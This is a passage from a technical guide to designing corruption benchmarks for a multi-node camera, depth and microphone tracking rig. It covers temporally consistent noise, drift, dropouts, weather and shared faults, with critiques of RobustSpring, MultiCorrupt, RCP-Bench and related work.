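The rig's specification computes the noise seed from the recording, node, sensor and frame number. That rule suits photon noise, but it would give a dirty lens new dirt in every frame. The seed for dirt should leave out the frame number, and the seed for fixed-pattern noise should also leave out the recording, because the pattern belongs to the sensor. Hefny and colleagues keep lens dirt constant across frames and generate the texture of a cracked lens once per sequence.

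### Drift

A first-order autoregressive process is a simple model of drift. Each value is a slightly shrunken copy of the previous one plus a small random change:

z_t = a · z_(t−1) + √(1 − a²) · ε_t, with a = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here ε_t is a fresh Gaussian random number with a standard deviation of 1, Δt is the time between frames, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the influence of earlier values fades. The square root keeps the standard deviation of z at 1 for any a. The first value should come from the same Gaussian distribution so that recordings don't all start at the average.

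At 15 frames per second with a time constant of 2 seconds,

a = e^(−1/30) ≈ 0.967

The correlation between two values is 0.967 for neighbouring frames and 0.37 for frames 2 seconds apart. The builder should store the time constant rather than the coefficient, because a coefficient of 0.967 at 30 frames per second would give a time constant of only 1 second.

To simulate a drifting exposure, the program multiplies the linear light by 2^(s · z), where s is the strength in stops (one stop is a doubling of the light). With s = 0.5, the light typically changes by about 9 per cent between neighbouring frames, which is rough for a camera that adjusts its exposure gradually. Passing the series through a second filter makes it smoother:

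u_t = a · u_(t−1) + (1 − a) · z_t

Multiplying u by 1.41 restores the original strength. The typical change between frames falls to about 1 per cent, and the correlation now takes 4.3 seconds to fall to 0.37. The filter needs time to settle, so the program should start the series about 20 seconds before the first frame.

### Rain and snow

The program fills a box of air in front of the camera with drops and gives each one a position and a falling speed. For every frame, it moves each drop by its speed times Δt, adds a new drop at the top for each one that has left the box, and projects all the drops into the image.

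How much this matters depends on the frame rate. A 2 mm raindrop falls 43 cm between frames at 15 frames per second. With the 4 mm lens from the blur examples, it stays in view for five or six frames at 3 m but only about two at 1 m. A snowflake falling at 1 m/s stays in view for about 36 frames at 3 m. Redrawing the particles in every frame is therefore a small error for rain close to the lens and a serious one for snow.

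### Bursts of missing data

Network faults and loose plugs tend to interrupt a stream for several frames in a row. In a two-state model, a working stream fails with probability p in each frame, and a failed stream recovers with probability q. This gives

average burst length = 1 / q frames, share of frames lost = p / (p + q)

To lose 10 per cent of frames in bursts that average 6 frames, or 0.4 seconds, the builder sets q to 0.167 and p to 0.0185. A vehicle at 1 m/s moves 40 cm during an average burst. If the program instead drops each frame independently with 10 per cent probability, the average burst is 1.1 frames, and only one in 100,000 lasts 6 frames or longer, compared with 40 per cent under the two-state model.

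Hefny and colleagues drop frames either independently or at regular intervals. Photo-SLAM failed at a loss rate of about 46 per cent, at which independent drops leave an average gap of less than two frames. That threshold is therefore a poor guide to how Photo-SLAM would perform on a connection that fails for half a second at a time.

Using the same random number for a given frame at every severity level keeps the levels comparable. A working stream fails in the next frame if the number is below p, and a failed stream stays down if it is below 1 − q. If higher levels raise p but leave q unchanged, and p stays below 1 − q, every frame lost at level 1 is also lost at levels 2 and 3.

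Damage to compressed video also spreads over time, because a codec stores most frames as changes to other frames. A single wrong bit can disturb the picture until the next complete frame arrives. He et al. reproduce this effect by inserting bit errors into the encoded stream and then decoding it, an idea they took from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*. Drawing damaged blocks on each frame separately would not reproduce the spread.

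### Three common errors

Flicker appears when a program redraws a slow effect at random in every frame, so that the brightness pulses or patches of dirt jump around the image. Flicker can make the test too easy. Real dirt can hide a parked vehicle for the whole recording, but if dirt covers a fifth of the image and moves at random in every frame, the chance that it hides the vehicle in ten consecutive frames is about one in ten million. Flicker can also make the test too hard for a model that interprets changes in brightness as motion.

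Frozen noise is the opposite error. It often occurs when a program resets its random generator to the same seed before each frame to make results reproducible. The grain then stays in place like dirt on a window while the vehicle moves behind it. A model that subtracts neighbouring frames cancels frozen noise completely on the still background, whereas it would make fresh noise 1.4 times stronger. A model that averages ten frames, by contrast, cuts fresh noise to about a third but leaves frozen noise unchanged.

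Corrupting each clip of a recording separately causes jumps at the clip boundaries. At regular intervals, the exposure changes abruptly, the dirt moves and all the raindrops vanish at once. Generating the corruption for the whole recording before cutting it into clips avoids these jumps. It also prevents errors when several computers process different clips in parallel.

### Tests with frame differences and autocorrelation

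To test an effect, the builder runs the software twice, first with the random part of that effect on and then with it off, and subtracts the second result from the first. The scene and its motion cancel, leaving only the corruption, e. For noise and dirt, e is an image. For exposure, it can be one number per frame, the change in stops. Clipping and compression should be off in both runs because they alter e.

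Two measurements are enough for most effects:

D = (standard deviation of e_t − e_(t−1)) / (standard deviation of e_t)

ρ(k) = average of e_t · e_(t+k) / average of e_t²

D is the relative size of the frame differences, and ρ(k) is the autocorrelation over k frames. The average of e must be zero, so the builder first subtracts any nonzero average. For images, averages cover all pixels and frames.

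| Effect | D | ρ(1) | ρ(30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed pattern | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drift with a 2-second time constant | 0.26 | 0.967 | 0.37 |
| The same drift, smoothed | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Dropouts from the example (1 = lost, 0 = received) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

A flickering exposure gives a D of 1.41, compared with 0.26 for a smooth drift. Frozen noise gives 0, compared with 1.41 for noise that is redrawn every frame. To find jumps at clip boundaries, the builder measures D separately for pairs of frames on either side of a cut. If every clip restarts the drift, D is more than five times larger across cuts than within clips.

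Testing drift this way requires a long recording. With a 2-second time constant, an hour contains roughly 900 independent stretches, while a 10-second clip contains two or three, so the autocorrelation of a single clip can be far from 0.37 even when the code is correct.

These tests don't work for rain, because a drop has left its pixel by the next frame whether or not it follows a path. It is easier to save each drop's ID and position and check that it moved the right distance between frames.

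### RobustSpring

In RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues applied 20 corruptions to the 2,000 test images (1,000 stereo pairs) of Spring, a set of computer-generated stereo videos, producing 40,000 corrupted images. Spring's publishers keep the true depth and camera positions of the test videos secret, so Oei and colleagues estimated both. They estimated depth from the disparity between the two views, which they predicted with the optical flow model MS-RAFT+, and camera positions with COLMAP, a program that reconstructs them from the images.

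They made 16 of the 20 corruptions consistent over time, between the two views or in depth. The main cases are:

| Corruption | Over time | Between the two cameras | Uses depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, colour vividness | Constant | Same change | No |
| Defocus, Gaussian blur, pixelation, JPEG | Constant settings | Same settings | No |
| Frost | Pattern persists | Different patterns | No |
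| Motion blur | Follows the motion in the image | Depends on each view | Only indirectly |
| Fog | Stays part of the 3D scene | Same fog, seen from two positions | Yes |
| Rain, snow | Particles follow 3D paths | Same particles, seen from two positions | Yes |
| Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse noise | New in every image | Independent | No |

The other four are glass blur, zoom blur, elastic transform and spatter. The elastic transform changes smoothly between frames, as if the viewer were looking through water.

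The scheme is sensible, but it leaves out two of the five kinds of change. There are no dropouts, and exposure never drifts because the brightness offset is the same in every frame. JPEG also compresses each image separately, so it doesn't reproduce how a video codec spreads errors across frames.

To simulate rain and snow, Oei and colleagues extended an earlier two-frame particle method to longer paths and two cameras, and improved how overlapping particles blend. These two corruptions degraded the predictions of the nine optical flow models the most. For four of the models, the table gives the average shift in pixels between predictions on clean and corrupted video.

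| Model | Colour | Blur | Noise | Quality | Weather | Average of all 20 | Median of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| GMFlow | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| RAFT | 1.1 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

FlowNet2 ranks eighth of the nine models by average and third by median. It handles noise better than any other model, but rain shifts its predictions by 64 pixels and snow by 40. SEA-RAFT ranks first on both measures, but it may have had an advantage from fine-tuning on Spring. According to the main text, no model was fine-tuned on Spring, but the appendix lists a Spring version of SEA-RAFT.

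When Oei and colleagues left out all the pixels that rain had changed, about 90 per cent of the image, the rain scores changed by at most 5 per cent. Most of the models' errors were in the background around the drops, because the models spread the drops' motion to the scene behind. A tracker in the courtyard could make a similar mistake.

Patterns that stay on the lens were harmful too. Frost shifted SEA-RAFT's predictions by 7.6 pixels and spatter by 8.9, compared with 1.2 for fog. Fog hides the scene but adds no texture for a model to follow.

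For stereo matching, noise and weather were again the worst corruptions, but which was worse depended on the model. Gaussian noise shifted LEAStereo's disparities by an average of 81 pixels and RAFT-Stereo's by 20, while rain shifted LEAStereo's by 22 and RAFT-Stereo's by 79. Training data also mattered. The standard deviation of the shift across the 20 corruptions was 31 pixels for this version of LEAStereo but only 5 for a version trained on KITTI.

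### Moving particles and frame-by-frame translation

GRAPE-Bench, by He and colleagues, has 10,841 corrupted videos with three questions each. Its rain and snow are made of several layers of particles that follow continuous paths. Its fog is a smooth pattern that drifts across the picture, and the drops on a wet lens stay in place.

The 23 models lost an average of 8.9 percentage points in rain, 9.5 in snow and 8.7 in fog. They lost 20.1 points with a partly obscured glass pane, 14.1 with defocus and 10.6 with lens drops, but only 4.4 with bit errors. Lasting faults may do more harm than passing ones, since a model can look at other frames when a fault is brief. These results can't confirm that, because He and colleagues didn't match the faults for strength and the weather videos are different from the others.

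Continuous rain paths probably had little effect on these scores, because most of the models received one or two frames per second, or at most 32 frames from the whole clip. At two frames per second, a raindrop falls more than 3 m between frames, so the same drop rarely appears twice. A tracker that processes every frame is a better test of continuous paths.

Hefny and colleagues take a different approach, turning day into night with a neural network that processes each frame separately. They acknowledge that the result may flicker. The network can change a wall's texture slightly or place a lamp's glow differently from one frame to the next, and programs that estimate a camera's path rely on matching such details across frames. Hefny and colleagues nonetheless consider the method suitable because it largely preserves the layout of the scene.

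Their results support this for ORB-SLAM3 but leave it in doubt for GigaSLAM. At night with a fog visibility of 50 m, ORB-SLAM3's error was 0.21 m, compared with 0.13 m on the clean video, so any flicker did it little harm. GigaSLAM's error rose from 0.27 to 1.03 m at a visibility of 200 m. Fog is thin at that visibility, so most of the increase probably comes from the translation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of darkness from that of flicker. Rendering night with the same formula in every frame, as He and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

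### Does consistency change the scores?

RobustSpring, GRAPE-Bench and the tests by Hefny and colleagues each use only one temporal version of each corruption. None compares a consistent corruption with a frame-independent one of equal strength, so none isolates the effect of consistency.

Video recognition offers only indirect evidence about consistency over time. Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, include corruptions that exist only in video. According to *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (2023), models can recognise the actions in Kinetics mainly from what the frames contain, while SSV2 contains more information about change over time. Comparing results on the two benchmarks could show whether corruptions harm performance more on tasks that depend on motion. But the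 datasets also have different clips and classes, and the comparison wouldn't test the effect of keeping a corruption consistent.

This is easy to test on the rig. The builder generates a drifting exposure for a recording, then shuffles its values at random among the frames. Both versions contain the same exposures, so any difference in the tracker's error comes from their order. The builder can also shuffle the particle layers for snow, and compare fresh and frozen patterns of the same strength for noise. If the scores barely differ, a simpler program is enough for that fault and model.

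### Keeping sound and picture aligned

With audio at 16,000 samples per second and video at 15 frames per second, each frame spans 1,066.67 audio samples. A program that rounds this to 1,067 and counts frame by frame is 18,000 samples, or 1.1 seconds, late after an hour. The safe method is to specify each change in a corruption by its time in seconds and convert that time separately to a frame number and a sample number.

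Dropped frames can cause a larger error. If the program deletes 10 per cent of the frames from an hour of video and the player shows the rest at the normal rate, the picture ends six minutes before the sound. To prevent this, each remaining frame must keep its original timestamp. If the site's receiver repeats the last frame in place of a dropped one, the copy must keep that frame's noise, for the same reason as with GDTM's filled-in frames.

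Physical delays should stay in the data. Sound from a vehicle 3 m away arrives about 9 ms after the light, well under one frame. At 100 m the delay is 0.29 seconds, so a builder who adds both the headlights and the engine noise of a passing car at that distance should start the noise about four frames after the lights.

A clock fault needs its own model over time. A recorder whose clock runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 ms in an hour, slightly more than one frame. The offset grows steadily if the clock is never synchronised; otherwise it grows between corrections and drops back at each one. A constant offset is easier to program but reproduces neither pattern.

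To check the whole process, the builder inserts a simultaneous white flash and click near the start of a test recording and another pair near the end. After the recording runs through the software with every fault off, the flash and click in each pair should still coincide. If they are offset by the same amount at both ends, that suggests a fixed delay, such as one from a codec, while an offset that grows suggests a mistake in the frame or sample rate.

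## Corrupting several sensors and nodes together

A benchmark builder can combine single-sensor faults in several ways. One is to corrupt each sensor independently, at its own times and strengths. Another is to give every sensor the same severity level at the same moment but draw the random details of each stream separately. A third is to simulate one event, such as a shower, and calculate its effect on each sensor at that sensor's position. These methods test different things, even though a benchmark could label all of them "rain, all sensors, level 2".

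### What a common cause does to redundancy

If three nodes each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³ = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each node's failures come from an event that disables all three at once. That event is present 2 per cent of the time. In the remaining 98 per cent, each node fails on its own with probability q:

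0.02 + 0.98 · q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.082

P(all three fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 · q³ ≈ 0.0205

The rig is now blind about 2 per cent of the time, twenty times as often as before. In an hour of video at 15 frames per second, that is about 1,100 frames instead of 54. Each node still fails 10 per cent of the time, so tests of one node at a time would give the same result in both cases. At least one node is down 24 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent before.

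The same thing happens when nodes become less accurate without failing. If each node's position estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of the three estimates has an error of

10 cm · √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

This is 5.8 cm for independent errors, 8.2 cm for a correlation of 0.5 and 10 cm for identical errors, in which case the extra nodes don't improve accuracy. Shared errors are also harder to detect. A fusion model can learn to give less weight to a node whose readings differ from those of the other two, but three nodes with the same error produce consistent readings.

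### A model of a shared event

A simple model gives the severity s for sensor type m at node n and time t:

s(n, m, t) = k(m) · a(n) · E(t) + ℓ(n, m, t)

- **E** is the strength of the common event, for example rainfall in millimetres per hour.
- **a** is the node's exposure, the share of the event that reaches it, from 0 to 1.
- **k** is the sensor's sensitivity, which converts the event into the fault's own unit.
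- **ℓ** is the local term, for anything that affects only this sensor, such as a dirty lens.

Suppose a depth camera records 2 false points per frame for every 1 mm/h of rain. In a 20 mm/h shower, the camera at an open node records 40 false points per frame and the one at a half-sheltered node records 20. A scratched window on one of the cameras might add 5 more.

The local term controls how closely the nodes' severities follow each other. For two equally exposed sensors of the same type, the correlation between their severities is

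ρ = σ_E² / (σ_E² + σ_ℓ²)

where σ_E is the standard deviation of the shared part and σ_ℓ that of the local part. If the shared part varies by 4 points and the local part by 2, the correlation is 0.8.

Multiplying the rain rate by a constant is only an approximation of shelter, because a wall that stops half the drops doesn't change the size of the rest. By the drop formula used for camera rain, a 20 mm/h shower has about 410 drops larger than 1 mm per cubic metre, so blocking half of them leaves about 205. A 10 mm/h shower has about 250, and they are smaller on average. The program should therefore remove drops from the 20 mm/h shower instead of rendering a weaker one. Exposure can also depend on the sensor. A roof keeps drops off a camera, but a microphone beneath it still picks up the rain, possibly more loudly.

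Some causes affect only one node. A failing power supply interrupts all the sensors on its pole, and a knock turns them all by the same angle. Sensors can also interfere with each other. *DSRC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for vehicles that share lidar data, includes this kind of crosstalk. The three depth cameras in the courtyard could interfere in a similar way, and switching one off would then improve the data from the others.

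### One rainfall rate for every sensor

The model needs a value of E that has the same physical meaning for every sensor. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) provides this for cameras and lidar. Its benchmark, AI-MSF, corrupts KITTI driving data with rain of 10, 25 or 50 mm/h and with fog at visibilities of 104, 80 or 51 m. Each sensor has its own physical model, which takes the same rainfall rate or visibility as input. *MultiCorrupt* does the same for fog, at visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m, and for snowfall, at 5, 35 and 70 mm/h.

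Gao and colleagues tested seven fusion systems that detect objects, track them or complete sparse depth maps. On average, the systems kept 72 per cent of their clean performance in rain and 29 per cent in fog. Rain and fog always affected both the camera and the lidar, however, so these scores don't show how much of the loss comes from corrupting the two together. Much of it could come from the lidar alone, because all seven systems scored zero without any lidar data, while three scored zero without camera data. To measure the effect of a shared fault, a builder also needs runs in which the same rain affects only one sensor.

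To check realism, they trained classifiers to distinguish real rain or fog from clear weather. The classifiers correctly classified 98.0 per cent of the simulated rain and 98.6 per cent of the simulated fog. This is a fairly easy test, since the simulation only has to look more like bad weather than like clear weather. It also doesn't check whether the two sensors agree, so a classifier might well accept an image with 10 mm/h of rain paired with a lidar scan at 50 mm/h.

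In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao and colleagues set the rain for each sensor on an unrelated scale.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: density of the drawn rain layer | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lidar: rainfall rate in LISA | 0.20 | 1.5625 | 7.29 |

The camera setting doesn't specify a rainfall rate, whereas LISA uses millimetres per hour. Even at the hard level, the lidar rate is below the 10 mm/h that Halder and colleagues call moderate. From medium to hard, the camera setting doubles while the lidar rate rises by a factor of 4.7. A fusion model that does well at the hard level by relying on lidar may do so because the lidar data simulates light rain while the image shows a downpour.

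Their fog has a similar problem. The lidar settings are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06, which make sense as extinction coefficients per metre and would correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 m. The images get a fog effect from a graphics library and a grey mask of 10, 30 or 50 per cent. On its own, the 50 per cent mask matches the densest lidar fog only for objects about 12 m away.

Some effects require sensors to share only the event's strength, while others require shared details as well. A builder can decide which applies by comparing the distance between the sensors with the size of the pattern. The colour and depth cameras on one pole are a few centimetres apart, so a drop close to one is usually close to the other, and a false depth point should have a matching streak or blur in the image. Cameras on different poles, 5 m apart, have different drops in front of them. A drop midway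 between them is visible to both in principle, but with the 4 mm lens it is only about one pixel wide. The nodes therefore share mainly the rainfall rate, wind and timing. Photon and electronic noise are separate for every sensor, however close the sensors are.

### Timing and calibration faults

Fusion requires data from different sensors to match in time and position. *MultiCorrupt* tests faults in each at three levels. For timing, it replaces 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the frames with frozen ones. For position, it rotates one sensor's data relative to the other's by 1°, 2° or 3°, again in 20, 40 or 60 per cent of cases. Averaged over the levels, five object detectors kept 74 to 79 per cent of their clean score with timing faults and 69 to 81 per cent with position faults. CMT, which partly learns how to align the two kinds of data, was the most robust to rotation.

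Higher rotation levels increase both the angle and the number of affected frames, so the results can't separate their effects. Randomly rotating individual frames is suitable for simulating a rattling mount, but simulating a camera that has been knocked out of position requires the same error throughout the recording.

Gao and colleagues rotated the lidar by a constant angle and found that the effect depended heavily on the axis. At 2° around the X or Z axis, the seven systems kept between 44 and 80 per cent of their performance. At 2° around the Y axis, six of them scored zero according to the paper's results table (five according to its text), and even at 0.5° the three object detectors kept less than half of their performance. Axis letters differ between datasets, so benchmark builders should describe the movement in words, for example "the camera turns to the left".

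On the rig, the effect of such a turn is easy to calculate. A node that turns by 2° misplaces a vehicle 3 m away by

3 m · tan 2° ≈ 10 cm

which is as large as the whole clean error. If the pole turns, its camera, depth sensor and microphones still agree with each other but not with the other two nodes. If one camera slips in its bracket, it disagrees with its own depth sensor. The builder can simulate both without touching the recordings, by changing the stored rotation R for the whole node or for the one camera.

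The effect of a delay depends on which sensor is late. Gao and colleagues tested two trackers with delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A lidar delay of 0.3 seconds cut their performance by nearly 60 per cent, while the same camera delay cut it by 10 to 20 per cent.

Delays can also affect one node or all of them. If all three nodes are 67 ms late and the vehicle moves at 1 m/s, they all place it 6.7 cm behind its true position, so their estimates agree. If only one node is late, a plain average of the three positions is off by 2.2 cm, and the disagreement between the nodes reveals a fault. A benchmark that delays only one node at a time would miss the larger error.

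Shifting whole video frames can't produce an offset of less than one frame. *RCP-Bench*, a benchmark for vehicles that share camera data, has this limitation because its datasets contain no images between the recorded frames. To simulate a small clock error, the builder can change only the timestamps, but this works only if the fusion model uses exact times. A model that pairs each frame with the nearest one from another node will usually make the same pairs after a 10 ms shift.

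### Noise at several microphones

For sound, coherence is the measure of how closely two microphones' signals match at a given frequency. A value of 1 means that they match perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. For diffuse noise, which arrives equally from all directions, it depends on the frequency f and the distance d between the microphones:

γ = sin(2πfd / c) / (2πfd / c)

where c is the speed of sound, 343 m/s. At 1 kHz, the coherence is about 0.87 for microphones 5 cm apart and almost zero for microphones 5 m apart. Within one of the rig's arrays, the microphones hear nearly the same low-pitched noise, whereas different nodes hear noise that is equally loud but otherwise unrelated.

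Two simple methods get this wrong within an array. If the builder draws separate noise for each microphone, averaging the four signals halves the noise level. With a coherence of 0.87 between every pair, averaging reduces the noise level by only 5 per cent, so separate noise makes the test much too easy at this frequency. If the builder instead copies one noise recording into all four channels, the noise reaches every microphone at the same instant, as it would from a single source directly above or below the array.

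Recordings made with the rig's own arrays have the right coherence, as long as the builder keeps the four channels together and starts them at the same sample. Without such recordings, the builder can mix many independent noises (60, for example) and assign each a different direction. Each noise then reaches the four microphones at slightly different times, depending on its direction. The largest delay over 5 cm is 0.15 ms, or 2.3 samples at 16 kHz, so the software must shift sound by fractions of a sample.

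A siren is different because it has one position. Its sound reaches each microphone after a delay of r / c and with a strength proportional to 1 / r, where r is the distance to that microphone. If a siren is 30 m farther from one node than from another, the sound reaches the farther node 87 ms later, which is more than one video frame. The courtyard's diagonal is only 7.8 m, so the delay between nodes there can't exceed 23 ms, but that is still about 360 audio samples. Inserting the siren at the same sample at every node effectively places it at equal distances from all of them, and a tracker that compares arrival times could wrongly locate it inside the courtyard.

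### One bad node or all of them

*RCP-Bench* shows how much the choice of affected nodes can change a result. An ego vehicle has to detect the objects around it, and its partner vehicles send it what their cameras have found. The benchmark has 14 corruption types and three main scenarios, in which corruption affects only the ego vehicle's cameras, only the partners' cameras, or all of them. It also includes mixed cases, such as a dark image for the ego vehicle and motion blur for its partners.

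The scores below are average precision in per cent on OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset. An object counts as detected if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Fusion model | All clean | Partners dark | Ego dark | All dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 68.4 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 0.05 |
| V2X-ViT | 58.6 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| CoBEVT | 40.5 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| F-Cooper | 34.9 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.5 |

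Late fusion, which merges each vehicle's finished detections, has the best score of the seven models in the first three columns. When every vehicle is in the dark, it detects almost nothing, and F-Cooper, the worst model on clean data, becomes the best. A team that tested only one-sided faults would choose late fusion, which could be the wrong choice for a vehicle driving at night with its partners.

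The faults don't have to be of the same type. Late fusion scored 9.9 when the ego vehicle was in the dark and its partners had motion blur, and 14.6 when all the vehicles had motion blur. The important factor seems to be that no vehicle has good images at that moment.

A model that used no partners scored 35.7 on clean images. In the column for dark partners, six of the seven fusion models scored lower than that, even though the ego vehicle's own images were clean. However, the models were trained separately, and F-Cooper scored slightly below 35.7 even with clean partners.

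*Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by running the same trained model, AttFuse, with and without its partners. The model scored 56.8 with clean partners and 38.3 alone. It scored 37.3 with partners in the densest fog and 36.5 with partners under the strongest motion blur, both lower than its score alone. In the other six settings, cooperation still helped, by between 0.5 and 14.7 points.

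Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside camera. The vehicle scored 1.65 alone, 10.8 with a clean roadside view and 1.5 with severe synthetic fog on the roadside images. Because the scores are so low, they treat the results as a check only of the effect's direction, not its size.

Their proposed remedy, AgentNorm, shows why a benchmark needs both one-sided and shared faults. Many networks contain layers that subtract an average μ from their internal values and divide by a standard deviation σ. Recalculating both from the test images can compensate for fog, but the usual method pools the images from all vehicles. With one partner and equal numbers of images, pooling shifts the ego vehicle's values by

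(μ_ego − μ_partner) / (2σ)

The partner's fog therefore distorts the processing of the ego vehicle's clean images. When the researchers pooled the values and then discarded the partners' data, the ego vehicle's own score dropped from 38.3 to between 31.6 and 34.7, depending on the corruption. AgentNorm calculates separate values for the partners and leaves the ego vehicle's values unchanged. In the densest fog, it raised AttFuse's score from 37.3 to 52.0, while pooling raised it to 40.7.

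If fog affects every agent equally, the two averages are the same and the shift is zero. Pooling is then the right method, and Wang and colleagues list a shared shift among the cases that AgentNorm doesn't fix. AgentNorm would look clearly superior on a benchmark with only one-sided fog, but its advantage would not show on one with only shared fog.

Their random seed depends on the frame, vehicle, camera, corruption type and severity, so every method gets identical input, as their comparison requires. But two cameras that look into the same fog bank get different fog patterns, so when several partners are in fog, the test applies fog of equal strength with separate noise for each camera.

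### A dusk rainstorm for the courtyard

The rig has no ego vehicle, because all three nodes contribute equally to one position estimate. Its combined test is a 20-minute shower at dusk within the 60-minute base dataset. All values are illustrative.

| Part of the event | Shared by | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Light | All nodes | 1/40 of the clean recording throughout, with one exposure policy for all cameras |
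| Rainfall | All nodes | Rises to 20 mm/h in 5 minutes, drifts around that value for 10, fades in 5 |
| Shelter | Sensors on one node | Node A gets all the drops, node B half, node C a tenth |
| Streaks and false depth points | Colour and depth camera of one node | Calculated from the same drops |
| Drops on the lens | Nothing | Up to 6 at node A, 3 at node B, none at node C |
| Sound of rain | Loudness: all nodes. Waveform: one array | SNR of 5 dB at the peak for a vehicle 2 m away, 3 dB lower at node C because of its roof |
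| Lamp | Nothing | In view of node B only, where it clips and shortens the exposure |
| Lost frames | Partly all nodes | 10% per node during the shower, a fifth of them from the common router |

The light stays constant so that moving the shower to another time doesn't also change the darkness. The program needs one seed for the site's rainfall, wind and router, one per node for its drops and array noise, and one per sensor for its electronic noise.

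The builder then runs each fusion model under these conditions:

| Condition | Runs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk without rain | 1 | The baseline for all the others |
| Shower at one node | 3 | Dependence on each node |
| Shower at two nodes | 3 | Whether one good node is enough |
| Shower in one kind of sensor, at all nodes | 3 | Dependence on each modality |
| A separate shower at each node, at random times | 5 | Independent faults |
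| Showers at the same time, with separate random details | 1 | The effect of coincidence |
| One shower for the whole site | 1 | The effect of shared details |

In the last three conditions, every sensor gets the same 20 minutes of damage at the same strengths. For the separate showers, the program moves each node's shower to a random starting time, wrapping around at the end of the hour. All three nodes are then in the rain together for an average of 1/27 of the hour, or about 2 minutes, compared with 20 minutes when the showers coincide. Five runs with different starting times reduce the influence of any one arrangement. For the separate showers, the program should also keep the 10 per cent frame loss at each node but draw the losses independently, with no shared router faults.

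If the error is higher with simultaneous showers than with separate ones, the increase comes from the showers happening at the same time. Any further difference in the run with a single shower comes from matching drops and coherent sound. That difference may be small for the cameras, since nodes so far apart capture almost none of the same drops, and larger for the microphones. If it is negligible for all the models, generating the random details separately is good enough and easier to program.

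These comparisons are uninformative if the corruption is too weak to affect the model. Zhang, Xu and Fu (2025), in *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents*, compared applying the same noise type to all modalities with applying a different type to each. At the highest noise strength, the error in the cleaned-up positions differed by less than 0.001 per cent from the error without noise. They interpret their results as robustness, but a change this small may also mean that the noise was negligible or never reached the part of the model that matters. Before comparing any combined conditions on the rig, the builder should check that the shower at a single node visibly raises the error of a tracker that uses only that node.

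## Scoring models and reading the results

The rig's faults, severity levels and combined conditions turn one hour of recordings into dozens of test sets. Comparing models fairly on these test sets also requires runs that show what each sensor contributes.

### Running the test

The builder should generate each corrupted version once from recorded seeds, save it, and run every model on the saved files. The tool published with *MultiCorrupt* does this by writing a corrupted copy of nuScenes to disk. An earlier benchmark added its faults while the model loaded the data, which made it hard to use with other detection software. The builder should also publish a checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) for each file, so that other laboratories can confirm they have the same data.

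Besides the two clean controls and every fault at every level, each fusion model needs two kinds of baseline:

- **Missing sensor:** the same fusion model with one sensor switched off.
- **Single sensor:** a separate model trained on one sensor alone.

The camera-off and depth-only baselines measure different things. A fusion model always trained with camera input may do badly when the camera is off, even if the depth data would have been enough for the task. A model trained only on depth shows how well the task can be done with those data alone.

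ImageNet-C's rule that no model should train on the test faults applies here. The models in *RobustA*, for example, trained only on clean data. The rule is harder to apply to published models. CMT, the most robust detector in *MultiCorrupt*, trained with randomly missing modalities, and missing cameras are one of the benchmark's ten faults. A benchmark builder can list such training beside the model's score.

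The amount of input also belongs on that list. Maharana and colleagues gave four of their models a single video frame per clip and two others the full video, so differences between the two groups don't come from robustness alone.

### How recompression changes a result

JPEG compression damages ImageNet-C's images only slightly, but a lossy format can also interact with the corruption. JPEG splits an image into 8 × 8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At a common quality setting of 75, the step for the finest brightness patterns is about 50, so rounding removes any of these patterns with a strength below about 25.

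On a plain wall, mild noise with a standard deviation of 5 pixel values (out of 255) gives each of these patterns a typical strength of 5, and JPEG erases practically all of them. When the noise is severe, with a standard deviation of 25, about a third survive. By removing this finest grain, JPEG could make the mild files easier for one model, while the block edges it introduces could make them harder for another.

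Compressing the clean files in the same way is a useful control, but compression affects clean and noisy images differently. At a fixed video bitrate, noise uses up bits that would otherwise describe the vehicle, so part of the measured loss still comes from compression.

Lossless files are large. One hour from one of the rig's colour cameras takes about 336 GB before compression. Storing eight faults at three levels for three cameras would take about 24 TB, and lossless compression shrinks noisy images very little. A builder without that much storage can publish the code, seeds and checksums so that each laboratory can generate the files when it needs them. If lossy storage is unavoidable, the results should include the format, encoder and quality setting.

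### Sequences as the unit for confidence intervals

An hour at 15 frames per second has 54,000 frames, but they are far from independent. A tracker that misplaces the vehicle in one frame will usually misplace it in the next. Suppose the builder splits the hour into 60 sequences of m = 900 frames, and two errors from the same sequence have an average correlation r. The n frames then carry as much information as

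n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent frames. With r = 0.1, that is only 594. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is about ±0.8 cm, whereas treating the frames as independent would give ±0.08 cm.

The bootstrap avoids having to estimate r:

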